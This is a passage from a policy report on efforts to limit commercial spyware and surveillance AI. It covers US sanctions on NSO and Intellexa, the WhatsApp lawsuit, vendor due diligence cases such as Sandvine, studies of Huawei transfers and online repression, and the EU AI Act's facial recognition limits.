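| September 2024 | Treasury sanctions | Five more people and one more company linked to Intellexa |
| 2024 | Visa restrictions | People linked to the spyware trade |

The Treasury sanctions, which include an asset freeze, are stricter than the Entity List.

The second Trump administration has relaxed some of these measures. It lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa in December 2025, according to Panagiotopoulos's *Will NSO’s US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (2026), although it reportedly does not plan to cancel the 2023 order on federal use. In September 2025, the Commerce Department wrote a rule to apply Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed firms, which could have mattered for a company as fragmented as Intellexa. It suspended the rule that November and later extended the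 suspension to 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

NSO is trying to get off the Entity List. American investors led by the film producer Robert Simonds agreed to buy the company in 2025. It then appointed David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel and once Donald Trump's bankruptcy lawyer, as chairman. Panagiotopoulos calculates that NSO spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying between 2020 and 2024. He also suggests that a new American corporate structure could make the listing redundant, because the list applies only to foreign companies. In June 2026, WhatsApp still described NSO as blacklisted in a statement reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *WhatsApp seeks contempt ruling against spyware company NSO Group* (2026).

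### How much the listing hurt NSO

NSO's finances deteriorated sharply after November 2021. The company laid off about 100 employees in 2022 and defaulted on roughly $500 million of debt, and creditors foreclosed on its parent company in 2023, according to The Record's *NSO Group damages in WhatsApp spyware case*. The American investors agreed to buy the company for only several tens of millions of dollars, according to Calcalist's *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors, ending Israeli control of Pegasus*.

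The listing was probably an important cause, but NSO was already fragile. Its lenders had financed a buyback of shares from an American private equity fund, leaving the company with a very large debt. 9to5Mac, summarising a *Financial Times* investigation, reports that NSO was so short of cash that it risked missing its payroll for November 2021. The listing came that month, so it can hardly have caused the shortage, though it would have made new loans and customers harder to find.

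The cash crisis also shows how sanctions can backfire, because a firm that loses reputable customers has more reason to sell to risky ones. NSO's chief executive at the time responded to the crisis by proposing to sell to governments that the company's own rules had treated as too risky. There is no evidence of how many such sales followed, if any.

Reports conflict on whether NSO's finances have recovered. Calcalist cites people familiar with the company as saying that, after years of losses, it was close to breaking even or even making a slight profit. But court filings showed that its loss grew from $9 million in 2023 to $12 million in 2024, while its bank balance fell from $8.8 million to $5.1 million, according to Calcalist's *NSO seeks new trial after $168 million jury verdict in WhatsApp case*. These accounts could both be true if business improved in 2025. NSO also had reason to present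 its finances as weak to a court deciding damages and as healthy to a buyer.

Candiru also received new investment from the American company Integrity Partners in early 2025, while it was on the Entity List, according to *Mythical Beasts* by the Atlantic Council researchers Graham, Roberts and Bansal (2025). The Entity List doesn't forbid investment, so the gap is in the rule, although the researchers call it an enforcement gap. Their data show far more American investors in spyware in 2024 than a year earlier.

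### Predator's decline and return

The closest thing to a before-and-after measurement comes from Recorded Future, which tracks the servers that Predator's customers use. Its *Predator Spyware Infrastructure Returns Following Exposure and Sanctions* (2024) describes a sharp fall in activity in 2024, after the sanctions and a series of public reports about Intellexa, and a return by September that year in countries including Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

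Recorded Future's *Predator Still Active, with New Client and Corporate Links Identified* (June 2025) listed 13 countries where the company had found suspected Predator operators over the previous two years. Recorded Future judged that fewer were active by then. The table combines these findings with a December 2025 update described in The Record's *Researchers find Predator spyware is being used in several countries, including Iraq*.

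| Country | Observed activity |
|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan, Mongolia | Active in December 2025 |
| Angola | Stopped around September 2024, resumed in early 2025, active in December 2025 |
| Mozambique | Began in the first half of 2024, active until at least late June 2025 |
| DR Congo | Stopped in September 2024 |
| Egypt, Botswana, Trinidad and Tobago | Went silent in spring or summer 2025 |
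| Iraq | New evidence of use in December 2025 |

At least five of the 13 governments appear to have stopped, although Angola later resumed, and Iraq was a new addition. It is hard to say whether sanctions were responsible. The Congolese operator stopped about two weeks after Recorded Future exposed it on 5 September 2024, but the Treasury also announced its second round of sanctions that month. Recorded Future credits public reporting for some shutdowns, and says sanctions and exposure together raised Intellexa's costs. Mozambique's operator started work around the time of the first Treasury sanctions.

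The fall may also be partly an illusion, because Predator's operators changed their methods to avoid detection. They added a fourth layer of servers between the target's phone and the customer, and relied less on web addresses that imitated local news sites. What researchers count is

observed operators = actual operators × share detected.

If 12 governments use Predator throughout a period, but the share detected falls from three quarters to half, the number of detected users drops from nine to six even though no government has stopped using it. The Record gives a similar warning about the 2025 slowdown.

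Google saw much less effect from the sanctions. In December 2025 its researchers wrote that Intellexa was "evading restrictions and thriving", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted by Predator* (2025). Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) quotes Google as saying that it warned the owners of several hundred accounts in countries including Egypt, Pakistan and Tajikistan. Egypt's appearance on this list could mean that its operator had only moved to servers that Recorded Future did not recognise. But some of the targeting may have happened before the Egyptian servers became inactive, so Google's findings don't necessarily conflict with Recorded Future's.

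Sanctions probably raise operating costs even for the spyware firms that survive them. *Intellexa's Global Corporate Web* (Vögele, 2025) argues that sanctions make it harder for these firms to get technology and technical support, and may push them towards informal suppliers. It does not estimate the added cost.

### Where the buyers went

A government that stops using Predator may have switched to another product. Feldstein and Kot found that governments had moved from older suppliers, especially Germany's FinFisher and Italy's Hacking Team, to NSO, Cytrox and Candiru. Hacking Team's products were in use in 41 countries in 2015, when hackers published its emails, invoices and source code. The company never fully recovered and later renamed itself Memento Labs. German authorities raided FinFisher, which then became insolvent and had closed by March 2022.

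American sanctions caused neither collapse, but the sequence is good evidence that demand continues after a leading vendor collapses. It is weaker evidence about the rate at which vendors are replaced. NSO was already a major supplier years before FinFisher closed, so some governments probably switched because Pegasus was better. Others used several products at once. Egyptian operators, for instance, had both Pegasus and Predator on the phone of the opposition politician Ayman Nour. A government like that may not need to buy a replacement if it loses one vendor.

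After the NSO listing, Predator became a favoured alternative. In a 2024 deposition reported by Courthouse News, NSO's chief executive, Yaron Shohat, said he believed several competitors had developed capabilities like those at issue in the WhatsApp lawsuit. Feldstein and Kot also describe a growing group of small vendors and hackers for hire, some of whom adapt free software. Their tools are cruder than those of the top firms, but may be enough to hack an activist who clicks on a malicious link.

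The Atlantic Council's studies help explain why governments that impose sanctions lose track of the spyware trade. Spyware firms work through holding companies, suppliers and investors in many countries, and often change their names or move to another jurisdiction. Graham and colleagues also found resellers whose misleading contracts hid Pegasus sales to Mexican agencies. The number of organisations in their dataset has grown partly because they found older ones they had missed, so it can't be used to measure growth in the market.

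No one has tracked which customers of the sanctioned firms bought another product and which gave up on spyware. The British estimate of the number of countries with commercial spyware rose from 80 in 2023 to 100 in 2026, which gives little reason to think that many gave up.

### What the WhatsApp case added

WhatsApp sued NSO in October 2019 because NSO had used a flaw in the app's voice calls to install its Pegasus spyware on about 1,400 devices that May. A federal judge in California found NSO liable in December 2024, and in May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages.

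In October 2025, Hamilton decided that the punitive award was excessive and cut it to nine times the compensation, according to Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*. The total became

444,719 + 9 × 444,719 = $4,447,190.

That is still a lot for a company with $5.1 million in the bank, but it is less than NSO had spent on lobbying and is a small deterrent to a better-funded rival.

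Hamilton's permanent injunction threatened NSO more than the damages did. It bars NSO from targeting WhatsApp, creating accounts there or selling technology that interacts with it in any way without permission. NSO told the court that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025) reports that Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal, partly because NSO had not shown that it was likely to win. NSO has appealed the liability findings, the injunction and the damages, and the parties were still filing briefs in mid-2026, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

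Enforcing the injunction has proved difficult. In June 2026, WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt over 23 new accounts and a series of malicious links. She refused on 16 October because WhatsApp would not disclose in enough detail how it had traced the accounts and links to NSO, but she did not find that NSO had obeyed the order. WhatsApp feared that revealing its methods would help spyware makers avoid detection (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple had dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 for much the same reason.

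People whose phones NSO's customers hacked have had less success than WhatsApp in American courts. On 30 September 2026, a judge in California dismissed a case brought by Salvadoran journalists because they had not shown that it belonged there, according to *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* (Smalley, 2026).

The WhatsApp injunction has an advantage over sanctions because a change of government policy cannot lift it. But it binds only NSO and those acting with it, and protects only one app. A spyware maker can still look for flaws in another messaging service or in the phone's operating system. No published measurement shows whether Pegasus infections fell after October 2025.

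### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process to agree standards for the responsible use of commercial hacking tools. Because it is voluntary, it can include governments that would never join American sanctions. It deals with buyers as well as sellers, but it has no power to stop a sale. Recorded Future mentions it among the pressures that accompanied Predator's decline in 2024, though such a new diplomatic initiative is unlikely to have caused servers to be shut down within months.

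A voluntary process may also give vendors a reputation they haven't earned. NSO said in a transparency report that it had participated in one such process, but British and French officials told Panagiotopoulos that they had never invited the company. It had apparently sent a submission to a consultation open to anyone.

### Which lessons apply to cameras and facial recognition

Spyware makers have to update their product constantly. When Apple or Google fixes a security flaw that the spyware uses, the vendor has to find or buy another way in, and brokers have offered up to $20 million for the most powerful smartphone hacking tools. If a vendor runs out of money, its spyware soon works less well, even for governments that have already paid. By contrast, a street camera keeps recording if its manufacturer goes bankrupt, and face-matching software can go on working without updates. Sanctions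 on a camera maker would therefore mostly affect future sales, unless the buyer depends on the vendor's engineers.

The spyware sanctions also targeted an unusually concentrated market. About three quarters of the governments in Feldstein and Kot's inventory had bought from firms linked to Israel, and few competitors could match NSO. In surveillance AI, Chinese firms account for only about 26 per cent of recorded deals in autocracies and weak democracies, and ordinary cameras and recognition software are easy to find elsewhere. If buyers often replaced sanctioned spyware suppliers, we should expect them to replace sanctioned camera suppliers even more often.

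Israel, the largest spyware exporter, did not impose the American sanctions, but it is a close American ally, and NSO relied on Western lenders and hoped to sell to American police. China has no comparable reason to cooperate, and its camera makers have a huge home market and state finance. Financial pressure could still work on a smaller surveillance firm that needs Western investors. The Treasury's investment list delayed SenseTime's share sale, but only by weeks.

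Litigation is even harder to copy for AI surveillance. WhatsApp could sue NSO for misusing WhatsApp's servers, but a police camera usually doesn't break into any company's computers. Victims may have more success suing the buyer. In 2026 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Bahrain could not claim immunity from a suit by exiled dissidents over spyware (Pundyk, 2026, *U.K. Supreme Court Opens Door for Spyware Victims to Sue Foreign States*). But that case concerned surveillance on British soil, and most safe city systems watch people in the buyer's own country.

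Camera makers pose some of the same enforcement problems as spyware firms. They also sell through distributors and can set up new companies, so a government that wants its restrictions to last has to keep updating its blacklist and cover affiliates. It also has to convince vendors that it won't soon lift the restrictions. NSO, with a few million dollars in the bank, has spent years lobbying to get off the Entity List, and Hikvision, which has far more money, could wait much longer.

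## Vendor due diligence and refusals to sell

Surveillance companies can check their customers and refuse or cut off abusive governments without waiting for sanctions or a court order, a practice known as vendor due diligence. Some well-known companies have done this, but there is no good evidence that their refusals reduced the number of governments with surveillance systems. Sandvine, an internet equipment company, made the biggest documented withdrawal, largely under pressure from an American blacklisting.

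### What the UN principles ask of a vendor

The main international standard is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). It applies to companies of every size but is not legally binding.

A company that wants to sell facial recognition to a foreign police force should first assess the force, including its record and whether courts supervise it. The company should then use whatever influence it has to reduce the risks it finds. For example, its contract could forbid scanning faces at protests, give the company access to search logs and let it end support after abuse.

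Once the system is running, the company should monitor how the police use it and repeat the assessment when circumstances change, for example after a coup. If it can't stop an abuse, it should consider suspending the service or withdrawing. It should also weigh the harm that withdrawal might do, since the police may use the same software to find missing children.

The last step is remedy, which depends on the company's part in the harm. A company that caused or contributed to an abuse should help put it right, for example by paying compensation. If a company's only connection is that a customer misused its product, it should still try to stop the abuse, but the principles don't require it to compensate the victims. A vendor whose engineers helped police track a journalist has probably contributed, while one that sold the same police an ordinary server may not have. Many cases fall between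 these two, and vendors have an interest in playing down their part.

### Why the checks often fail

These steps are easier to follow in other industries. A clothing company can send an inspector to a factory and interview the workers, but a surveillance vendor's customer usually keeps its targets secret, and the targets may not know they are being watched. Abuses therefore tend to be exposed by outsiders. In January 2026, for example, The Guardian's *Jordan* (2026) described a report that Jordanian authorities appeared to be using an Israeli company's phone-cracking tool on pro-Gaza activists.

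The vendor may also be unable to see how its product is used after installation. Facial recognition software can run on police servers with no connection to the company that made it. A contract that forbids scanning protesters is then hard to enforce, because the vendor sees only what the police choose to show it. A vendor that supplies regular updates or its own engineers can see more and has more influence, but its staff may become involved in any abuse.

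Resellers make even the first check difficult. *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) describes an Atlantic Council report on brokers between spyware makers and governments. Ten resellers had helped NSO sell Pegasus. A 2021 sale of Intellexa's spyware to Bangladesh involved two intermediaries, one of them a Swiss company operating from the British Virgin Islands. A vendor in such a chain may not know who the final user is, or may use the chain to avoid knowing. According to the report, the spyware maker QuaDream founded a reseller, InReach, solely to promote its product outside Israel and get around EU export controls.

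The vendor also earns money from the customer it is supposed to investigate. Suppose a company makes a $10 million profit on $100 million in revenue, and one suspect customer pays it $5 million a year. Dropping that customer halves the company's profit if its costs stay the same. Experts interviewed for the Atlantic Council report said the prospect of high profits can outweigh non-binding advice on due diligence, especially for individuals and small firms.

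Under the UN principles, which the organisation Shift publishes online with commentary, governments have their own duty to protect people from abuses by companies. But in a surveillance sale, the government that should protect people from the vendor is often the customer, so any outside check has to come mainly from the vendor's home country.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2026) will require very large companies to follow much of this process from 26 July 2029. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national law. Companies will have to look for human rights risks, act on them, run a complaints procedure and report publicly. As a last resort, they may have to suspend a business relationship. Member states must set the maximum fine at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

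Amendments adopted in February 2026 limited the directive to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, and to foreign companies with turnover above €1.5 billion inside the EU. Separate thresholds apply to franchising and licensing businesses. *Corporate Environmental and Climate Due Diligence and Reporting in the EU* (Van den Berghe, Riccardi and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of companies covered at 2,907. Specialist spyware makers are almost certainly too small to be covered. At roughly eight yuan to the euro, even Hikvision would be covered only if it made more than about a third of its overseas sales in the EU.

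The directive mostly does not cover how the final customer uses a product. It covers a company's own operations, those of its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities". This chain includes the suppliers who help make a product but, once the product is made, only its distribution, transport and storage for the company. A large camera maker would have to check whether a lens supplier used forced labour, but not whether the police used its cameras to identify protesters. The directive also excludes the distribution of export-controlled products once a government has authorised the export. EU export law has a catch-all control based on end use, as Mondaq explains, but that control does not cover ordinary street cameras.

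An exception may apply where the vendor's own staff operate the system, because their work could count as the company's own operations. But the directive does not require a business partner to disclose classified information, so a security agency could still refuse to answer a vendor's questions.

The 2026 amendments also removed a requirement for member states to let victims sue over breaches of the due diligence rules. Rühl (2026) argues in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King* that member states should allow these lawsuits anyway. This would do little for people whom police had tracked with a company's cameras, since the directive does not require the company to check whether its cameras are used this way. A member state could go further than the directive, which allows more specific national rules for particular products. The European Commission must consider by July 2031 whether to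 change the directive's definition of the chain of activities.

### The limits announced by IBM, Microsoft and Google

Beraja and colleagues ran the only cross-country test of company refusals. Three of the 23 American companies in their trade data had announced limits on selling surveillance AI. By the researchers' account, IBM banned sales based on the buyer's regime type, Microsoft banned sales to police departments and Google banned all sales to governments. Google sells many other services to governments, so its ban presumably covers only surveillance AI.

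Beraja and colleagues tested whether these limits had pushed autocracies towards Chinese suppliers. Microsoft announced the first limit in 2018, so they separately analysed deals made by the end of 2017. Autocracies already favoured Chinese suppliers in those deals, though less strongly, so the researchers conclude that the American limits do not explain the preference.

That conclusion is reasonable for most of the tilt, but the test can't rule out a small contribution from the limits. The tilt grew after 2018, as we would expect if the limits sent some buyers to China, but the increase is well within the margin of error, and Chinese firms could have gained customers for many other reasons.

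The American figures show no sign that the limits reduced sales to autocracies. American sales leaned clearly towards mature democracies before 2018, but hardly at all in the full data. Limits aimed at autocracies should have made sales lean further towards democracies. But Microsoft's and Google's limits, as Beraja and colleagues describe them, depended on the type of customer and could have cut sales to democracies too. The other 20 companies may also have found new customers in autocracies.

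None of this shows whether refusals reduced adoption. The data record completed sales, so a government that IBM turned away appears only if it bought from someone else, and nothing marks it as a refused customer. A rough calculation suggests that any effect was small. American firms made about 9 per cent of the recorded deals in autocracies and weak democracies. If the three companies had an average share of those deals and stopped all of them, the share of purchases affected would be

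0.09 × 3/23 = 0.012, or about 1 per cent.

The three companies are large and may have made more than an average share of the American deals. Even if they had made half of them, their refusals would have affected less than 5 per cent of purchases, and some of those buyers would have found other vendors.

### Sandvine's withdrawal

Sandvine's deep packet inspection equipment can both manage and censor internet traffic. The Committee to Protect Journalists says that Sandvine's government customers included Egypt and Belarus. According to Law360, the US Commerce Department added the company to its Entity List in February 2024 because Egypt was using Sandvine's products to censor news and human rights activists.

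The US Commerce Department removed Sandvine from its Entity List on 21 October 2024. By then, Sandvine had left 32 non-democratic countries and was leaving another 24, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. It had also set up a committee to vet business decisions and added human rights experts to its leadership. It promised to use profits to protect human rights and to watch for misuse in the countries where it planned to stay. Sandvine (2024) announced that it was moving to selling only in democracies.

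The listing was probably the main reason for these changes. Paul, Weiss' *Sandvine Removed from Commerce Department’s Entity List* reports that Sandvine hired the law firm in response to the listing, to help it identify reforms and make its case to officials. The firm has an interest in advertising its success, but the speed of the changes fits its account. The listing can't explain all of them, since Sandvine had already left Pakistan in 2023. *Proceed with caution* (2024), by the digital rights group Access Now, credits both campaigners and targeted sanctions.

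Sandvine was easier to influence than Hikvision. It had a base in Texas and many customers in democracies, so it could give up its other markets and survive. Hikvision earns most of its revenue in China and could not satisfy the United States by leaving a few dozen small markets.

Selling only in democracies is also a simpler rule than judging each customer, because a company can apply it without finding out what a police force does in secret. But the rule can be too lenient, because democracies also misuse surveillance, and too strict, because an internet provider in an autocracy may want the equipment only to manage traffic. Since some customers may use it only for that, the 56 countries that Sandvine had left or was leaving can't be counted as 56 surveillance systems.

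Pakistan replaced Sandvine with a Chinese supplier, but there is no published account of what most of Sandvine's other former customers, including Egypt, did. The share of these countries that replaced Sandvine could therefore be very low or close to 100 per cent.

Campaigners also doubted whether the reforms would last. On 31 October 2024, Access Now and other groups wrote to Sandvine, asking it to commit publicly to the UN principles and to strengthen oversight of its reforms. The director of The Citizen Lab (2024), a Canadian research group that investigates spyware, signed the letter. The Commerce and State Departments had promised to monitor Sandvine's progress, and the threat of another listing gives the company a reason to keep its commitments.

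### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

A cloud provider can withdraw much faster than an equipment maker. In August 2025, journalists reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The next month, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit within Israel's defence ministry. It said that its own business records supported parts of the reporting and that it had not looked at the customer's data.

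Even a cloud provider may know little about what its customers do. Microsoft hosted the service but began the review only after journalists described what the unit was doing. It had not read the data, out of respect for the customer's privacy. That is normally a good rule for a cloud company, but it also makes surveillance by a customer harder to notice.

Microsoft's decision may have disrupted the unit's work without ending it. The unit had reportedly moved the recordings off Microsoft's servers within days of the first news reports, so it may already have found another place to keep them.

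### NSO's transparency reports

NSO has published reports on its own due diligence for several years. In its 2021 report, it said it had about 60 customers in 40 countries and had disconnected five since 2016 after investigating misuse. It put the lost revenue at more than $100 million. If these figures are right, NSO was willing to give up a lot of money in at least some cases. But it did not name the five customers, so outsiders could not check whether it had acted promptly or should have disconnected others.

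Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims*, found that NSO's report of 7 January 2026, unlike its earlier annual disclosures, did not give the number of customers it had rejected, investigated, suspended or terminated over human rights abuses. NSO described this as "a new phase of accountability". The company had a reason to appear responsible because it was campaigning to get off the Entity List.

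Even the old counts were hard to interpret, and without any counts we can't begin to compare vendors. Suppose one vendor suspends five of its 60 customers and another suspends none. The first may have worse customers, or the second may never investigate. To know which explanation is right, we would need to know how many complaints each vendor received, how many it investigated and what it found.

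### Voluntary checks and outside pressure

A vendor has a financial reason to drop a customer when

chance of exposure × cost of exposure > profit from the customer.

A credible threat of listing can make a company take its own checks more seriously. To use invented figures, suppose a customer brings in $5 million a year in profit, and there is a 10 per cent chance each year that its abuses become public. If the scandal would cost the vendor $20 million in lost business, the expected loss is $2 million a year, and the vendor makes more money by keeping the customer. If exposure would also lead to a listing that costs another $100 million, the expected loss rises to $12 million a year, and the vendor is better off dropping the customer.

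| Pressure on the vendor | Case | What the vendor did | Effect on buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly its own policy | IBM, Microsoft and Google | Announced limits on sales | Nobody has tracked refused buyers |
| News reports | Microsoft in 2025 | Disabled some services | The unit had reportedly moved its data |
| Entity List | Sandvine | Left dozens of countries and changed its leadership | Pakistan found a replacement; most others unknown |
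| Entity List and a lawsuit | NSO | Lobbied, appealed and published fewer details | No figures on infections since the injunction |

Sandvine changed the most of this small group, and it did so because of outside pressure. Such pressure did not always improve a vendor's behaviour. NSO was also on the Entity List, but it disclosed less in 2026 than before. NSO sells spyware to governments, so unlike Sandvine, it could not easily switch to ordinary commercial customers.

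The comparison is probably unfair to voluntary checks, because companies rarely announce that they have turned down a police force. Most known cases are ones where the checks failed and journalists or officials then stepped in.

Investors can also put pressure on a vendor. In December 2022, Norway's government pension fund excluded the Israeli surveillance company Cognyte because of the risk that it was contributing to serious human rights violations. An exclusion like this hurts the company only if enough investors stay away to lower its share price or make new funding more expensive. Selling the shares doesn't take money directly out of the company, because another investor buys them.

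NSO's experience suggests how hard that is. In January 2026, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group did not respond to investor guide on high risk technologies* reported that NSO had answered none of the due diligence questions written for investors, although it sent a general statement about balancing risk and need. By then, American investors had agreed to buy the company.

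## How law in the buying country limits purchase and use

A buyer refused by one vendor can look for another, but a law in the buying country applies to every supplier, including domestic ones. If a court forbids the police to scan faces in the street, switching from a Japanese system to a Chinese one doesn't make the scanning legal. In the earlier model of supply-side controls, this amounts to full coverage and a replacement rate of zero. The law's effect then depends only on the blocking rate, which here means how far the government obeys its own law.

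Most of these laws limit how governments use surveillance technology, not whether they buy it. The best cross-country evidence on use comes from Carter and Carter, who measured how online repression changed after countries received Huawei technology.

### Online repression after a Huawei project

The method, generalised synthetic control, estimates what would have happened in each recipient country without Huawei. It bases this estimate on trends shared by countries without Huawei projects and on at least five years of the recipient's earlier record.

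Suppose the shared trend rises by 0.5 points after the transfer, and the recipient had previously moved 1.2 times as much as the trend. We would expect its censorship score to rise by 0.6 without Huawei. If the score actually rises by 1.0, the estimated effect is

1.0 − (1.2 × 0.5) = 0.4.

A simple difference-in-differences calculation would assume that the recipient moved exactly in line with the other countries, and would put the effect at 0.5.

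Carter and Carter did this separately for autocracies and democracies, using V-Dem's expert ratings of four kinds of repression. The table gives the average effect of a transfer worth at least $1 million, with standard errors in brackets:

| Outcome | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | 0.399 (0.093) | 0.077 (0.052) |
| Internet shutdowns | 0.433 (0.102) | −0.125 (0.135) |
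| Social media monitoring | 0.395 (0.165) | 0.203 (0.135) |
| Arrests for online content | 0.207 (0.077) | −0.180 (0.176) |

All four kinds of repression increased in autocracies. On the filtering scale, the average autocracy scores 0.94, about the same as Uganda in 2021, and the average democracy scores −1.28, about the same as Canada or France. The effect on filtering is therefore

0.399 ÷ (0.94 + 1.28) = 0.18,

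or 18 per cent of the gap between them. Carter and Carter put the effects on filtering, shutdowns and monitoring at 20 to 25 per cent of the gap, and the effect on arrests at about 10 per cent. They found no consistent effect in democracies.

The evidence that the two groups differ is convincing for filtering and shutdowns but not for monitoring, the closest of the four to state AI surveillance. The two monitoring estimates differ by 0.19, which is less than the standard error of that difference, about 0.21 if we treat the groups as independent.

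The monitoring result also depends on which countries count as democracies. The main analysis uses a cutoff of 0.42 on V-Dem's democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1. In their appendix, Carter and Carter try a cutoff of 0.33, which moves some partly democratic countries into the democratic group. With this lower cutoff, the estimated effect on monitoring is 0.394 in democracies and 0.210 in autocracies. This suggests that monitoring increased most in countries near the cutoff, which hold elections but often have weak checks on the government in other respects.

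With a different statistical method, a form of difference-in-differences, the estimates show almost no effect on monitoring in autocracies (0.041, standard error 0.064), but they still show increases in filtering, shutdowns and arrests. Carter and Carter consider this method less suitable for Huawei's transfers, but we should have less confidence in the monitoring result because it disappears when the method changes.

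### How far the results apply to cameras

None of the four outcomes involves cameras or facial recognition, and most of the projects supplied ordinary communications equipment. Such equipment could affect censorship because Huawei's networks generally include middleboxes, devices that inspect internet traffic and can block websites. Researchers have documented these devices in 72 countries, and in at least 18 of those countries they have been used to censor the internet.

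Carter and Carter think safe city projects almost certainly help repression more than training courses for students do, but they can't test this because Huawei keeps the contract details secret. They did test whether the general growth of internet, broadband and telephone networks had the same effect as Huawei's projects, and found that it did not.

Another problem is that the outcomes are expert opinions, and experts who know that a country has bought Chinese technology may assume that it has become more repressive. To test this, Carter and Carter estimated the effects of Chinese development aid, weapons and official finance. If the experts were reacting to China's presence in general, aid, weapons and finance should also appear to increase repression.

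Carter and Carter conclude that they do not, but the results leave some doubt. Of the 24 estimates, five are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, when we would expect about one by chance. Official finance is associated with more social media monitoring in both autocracies and democracies. The experts may have been making assumptions about China, or the finance may have paid for technology that governments used for monitoring. A check with Freedom House's internet freedom scores gave broadly similar results, but those scores also rely on expert judgement and cover far fewer countries and years.

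Carter and Carter checked whether repression was already rising unusually fast before the transfers by hiding some of the earlier years from their model and testing whether it could predict the scores for those years. The predictions did not differ significantly from the real scores. However, a stricter test of whether any difference was demonstrably small was inconclusive for all four outcomes. The transfers they studied also end in 2017, before many current recognition systems existed.

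### Courts, civil society and the press

Carter and Carter then asked which democratic institutions protect people from misuse of the technology. They let the effect of a Huawei transfer vary with the strength of each institution. For the rule of law, which V-Dem scores from 0 to 1, the estimated effect on social media monitoring in a democracy is

1.426 − (1.780 × rule of law score).

At a score of 0.6, a transfer increases monitoring by about 0.36. At 0.8 the effect is zero, and at 0.9 it is slightly negative. The pattern is similar for civil society groups' freedom to organise and journalists' freedom from harassment. Fair elections seem to help much less, with no clear effect on monitoring.

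Carter and Carter present these results as tentative. The results come from the method they consider less suitable, and countries with strong courts usually also have a free press and active campaigners, so it is hard to tell which matters most. Still, the pattern makes sense, because an election every few years is a poor check on a secret monitoring programme if nobody can expose or challenge it in between.

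In Costa Rica, one of the largest recipients of Huawei technology, President Carlos Alvarado quietly created a data analysis unit in 2018. The unit collected confidential personal data from other government bodies. Alvarado later said this was to help design better policies. In 2020 prosecutors raided the presidential offices. Senior officials resigned, the legislature held hearings, and Alvarado closed the unit.

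Costa Rica's institutions therefore worked, but only after about two years. The case is weaker evidence about surveillance equipment, because Carter and Carter do not report that the unit used Huawei's technology. Prosecutors acted against the government's use of data, which could have come from any supplier's systems.

Under Edward Lungu, an elected president, Zambia's security forces used Huawei technology against journalists, and the country's institutions did not stop them. Carter and Carter found no consistent effect in democracies, but that result is an average that includes countries like Zambia, so it does not mean that every democracy is safe.

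### Surveillance imports and democratic decline

Unver and Ertan's *Democratization, state capacity and developmental correlates of international artificial intelligence trade* (2023) studied imports of AI and other high-tech products between 2010 and 2020, and found that Chinese exports were not associated with democratic decline in the importing countries. We might expect such a decline if Chinese technology strengthens repression in autocracies. The shift towards autocracy that critics attribute to Chinese AI also appeared among countries that imported American AI.

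This finding may not contradict Carter and Carter, because the two studies measured different things. An established autocracy can block more websites without becoming much less democratic, because it already lacks fair elections. Unver and Ertan also looked at AI and high-tech trade in general, while Carter and Carter looked at Huawei projects. Both findings could be right if the technology makes existing autocracies more repressive but seldom turns a democracy into an autocracy.

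Beraja and colleagues looked more narrowly at surveillance AI that countries imported during periods of high unrest. They compared the quality of elections around 2006 with its quality at the end of the 2010s, using an index that covers the opposition's freedom to run, media bias, violence and election monitors. The table shows how much the index changed for each standard deviation of extra imports during high unrest:

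| Imports | Change in election quality | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| From China, by autocracies and weak democracies | −0.56 | 0.21 |
| From China, by mature democracies | +0.09 | 0.03 |
| From the United States, by autocracies and weak democracies | −0.67 | 0.36 |

Among autocracies and weak democracies, Chinese imports are associated with a large decline in the index, of almost one standard deviation. The estimated decline for American imports is larger, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −1.4 to just above zero. We therefore can't tell whether American or Chinese technology does more harm. The small increase among mature democracies isn't reliable, because it becomes a decrease with some sets of controls.

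Beraja and colleagues do not treat the link between AI surveillance imports and weaker elections as causal, since a wish for tighter control may explain both. If so, blocking the imports would not change the government's main aim, and it could still ban opposition candidates or harass their supporters.

Surveillance could still help such a government stay in power. Of 21 autocracies and weak democracies with above-median Chinese imports during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. But with so few countries, a gap this large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. *Can Big Brother Travel?*, a 2025 University of Chicago thesis, found only limited evidence that Chinese surveillance products reduce unrest, and some that they may increase protest in the short term.

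### The EU's rules on live facial recognition

The European Union's AI Act directly limits police use of "real-time remote biometric identification" in public places, which includes cameras that check passers-by against a police watchlist. This is one of the AI practices the Act has banned since February 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

The ban has important exceptions. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended text, shows that police may use live recognition when it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

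- To search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people.
- To prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
- To find a suspect in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

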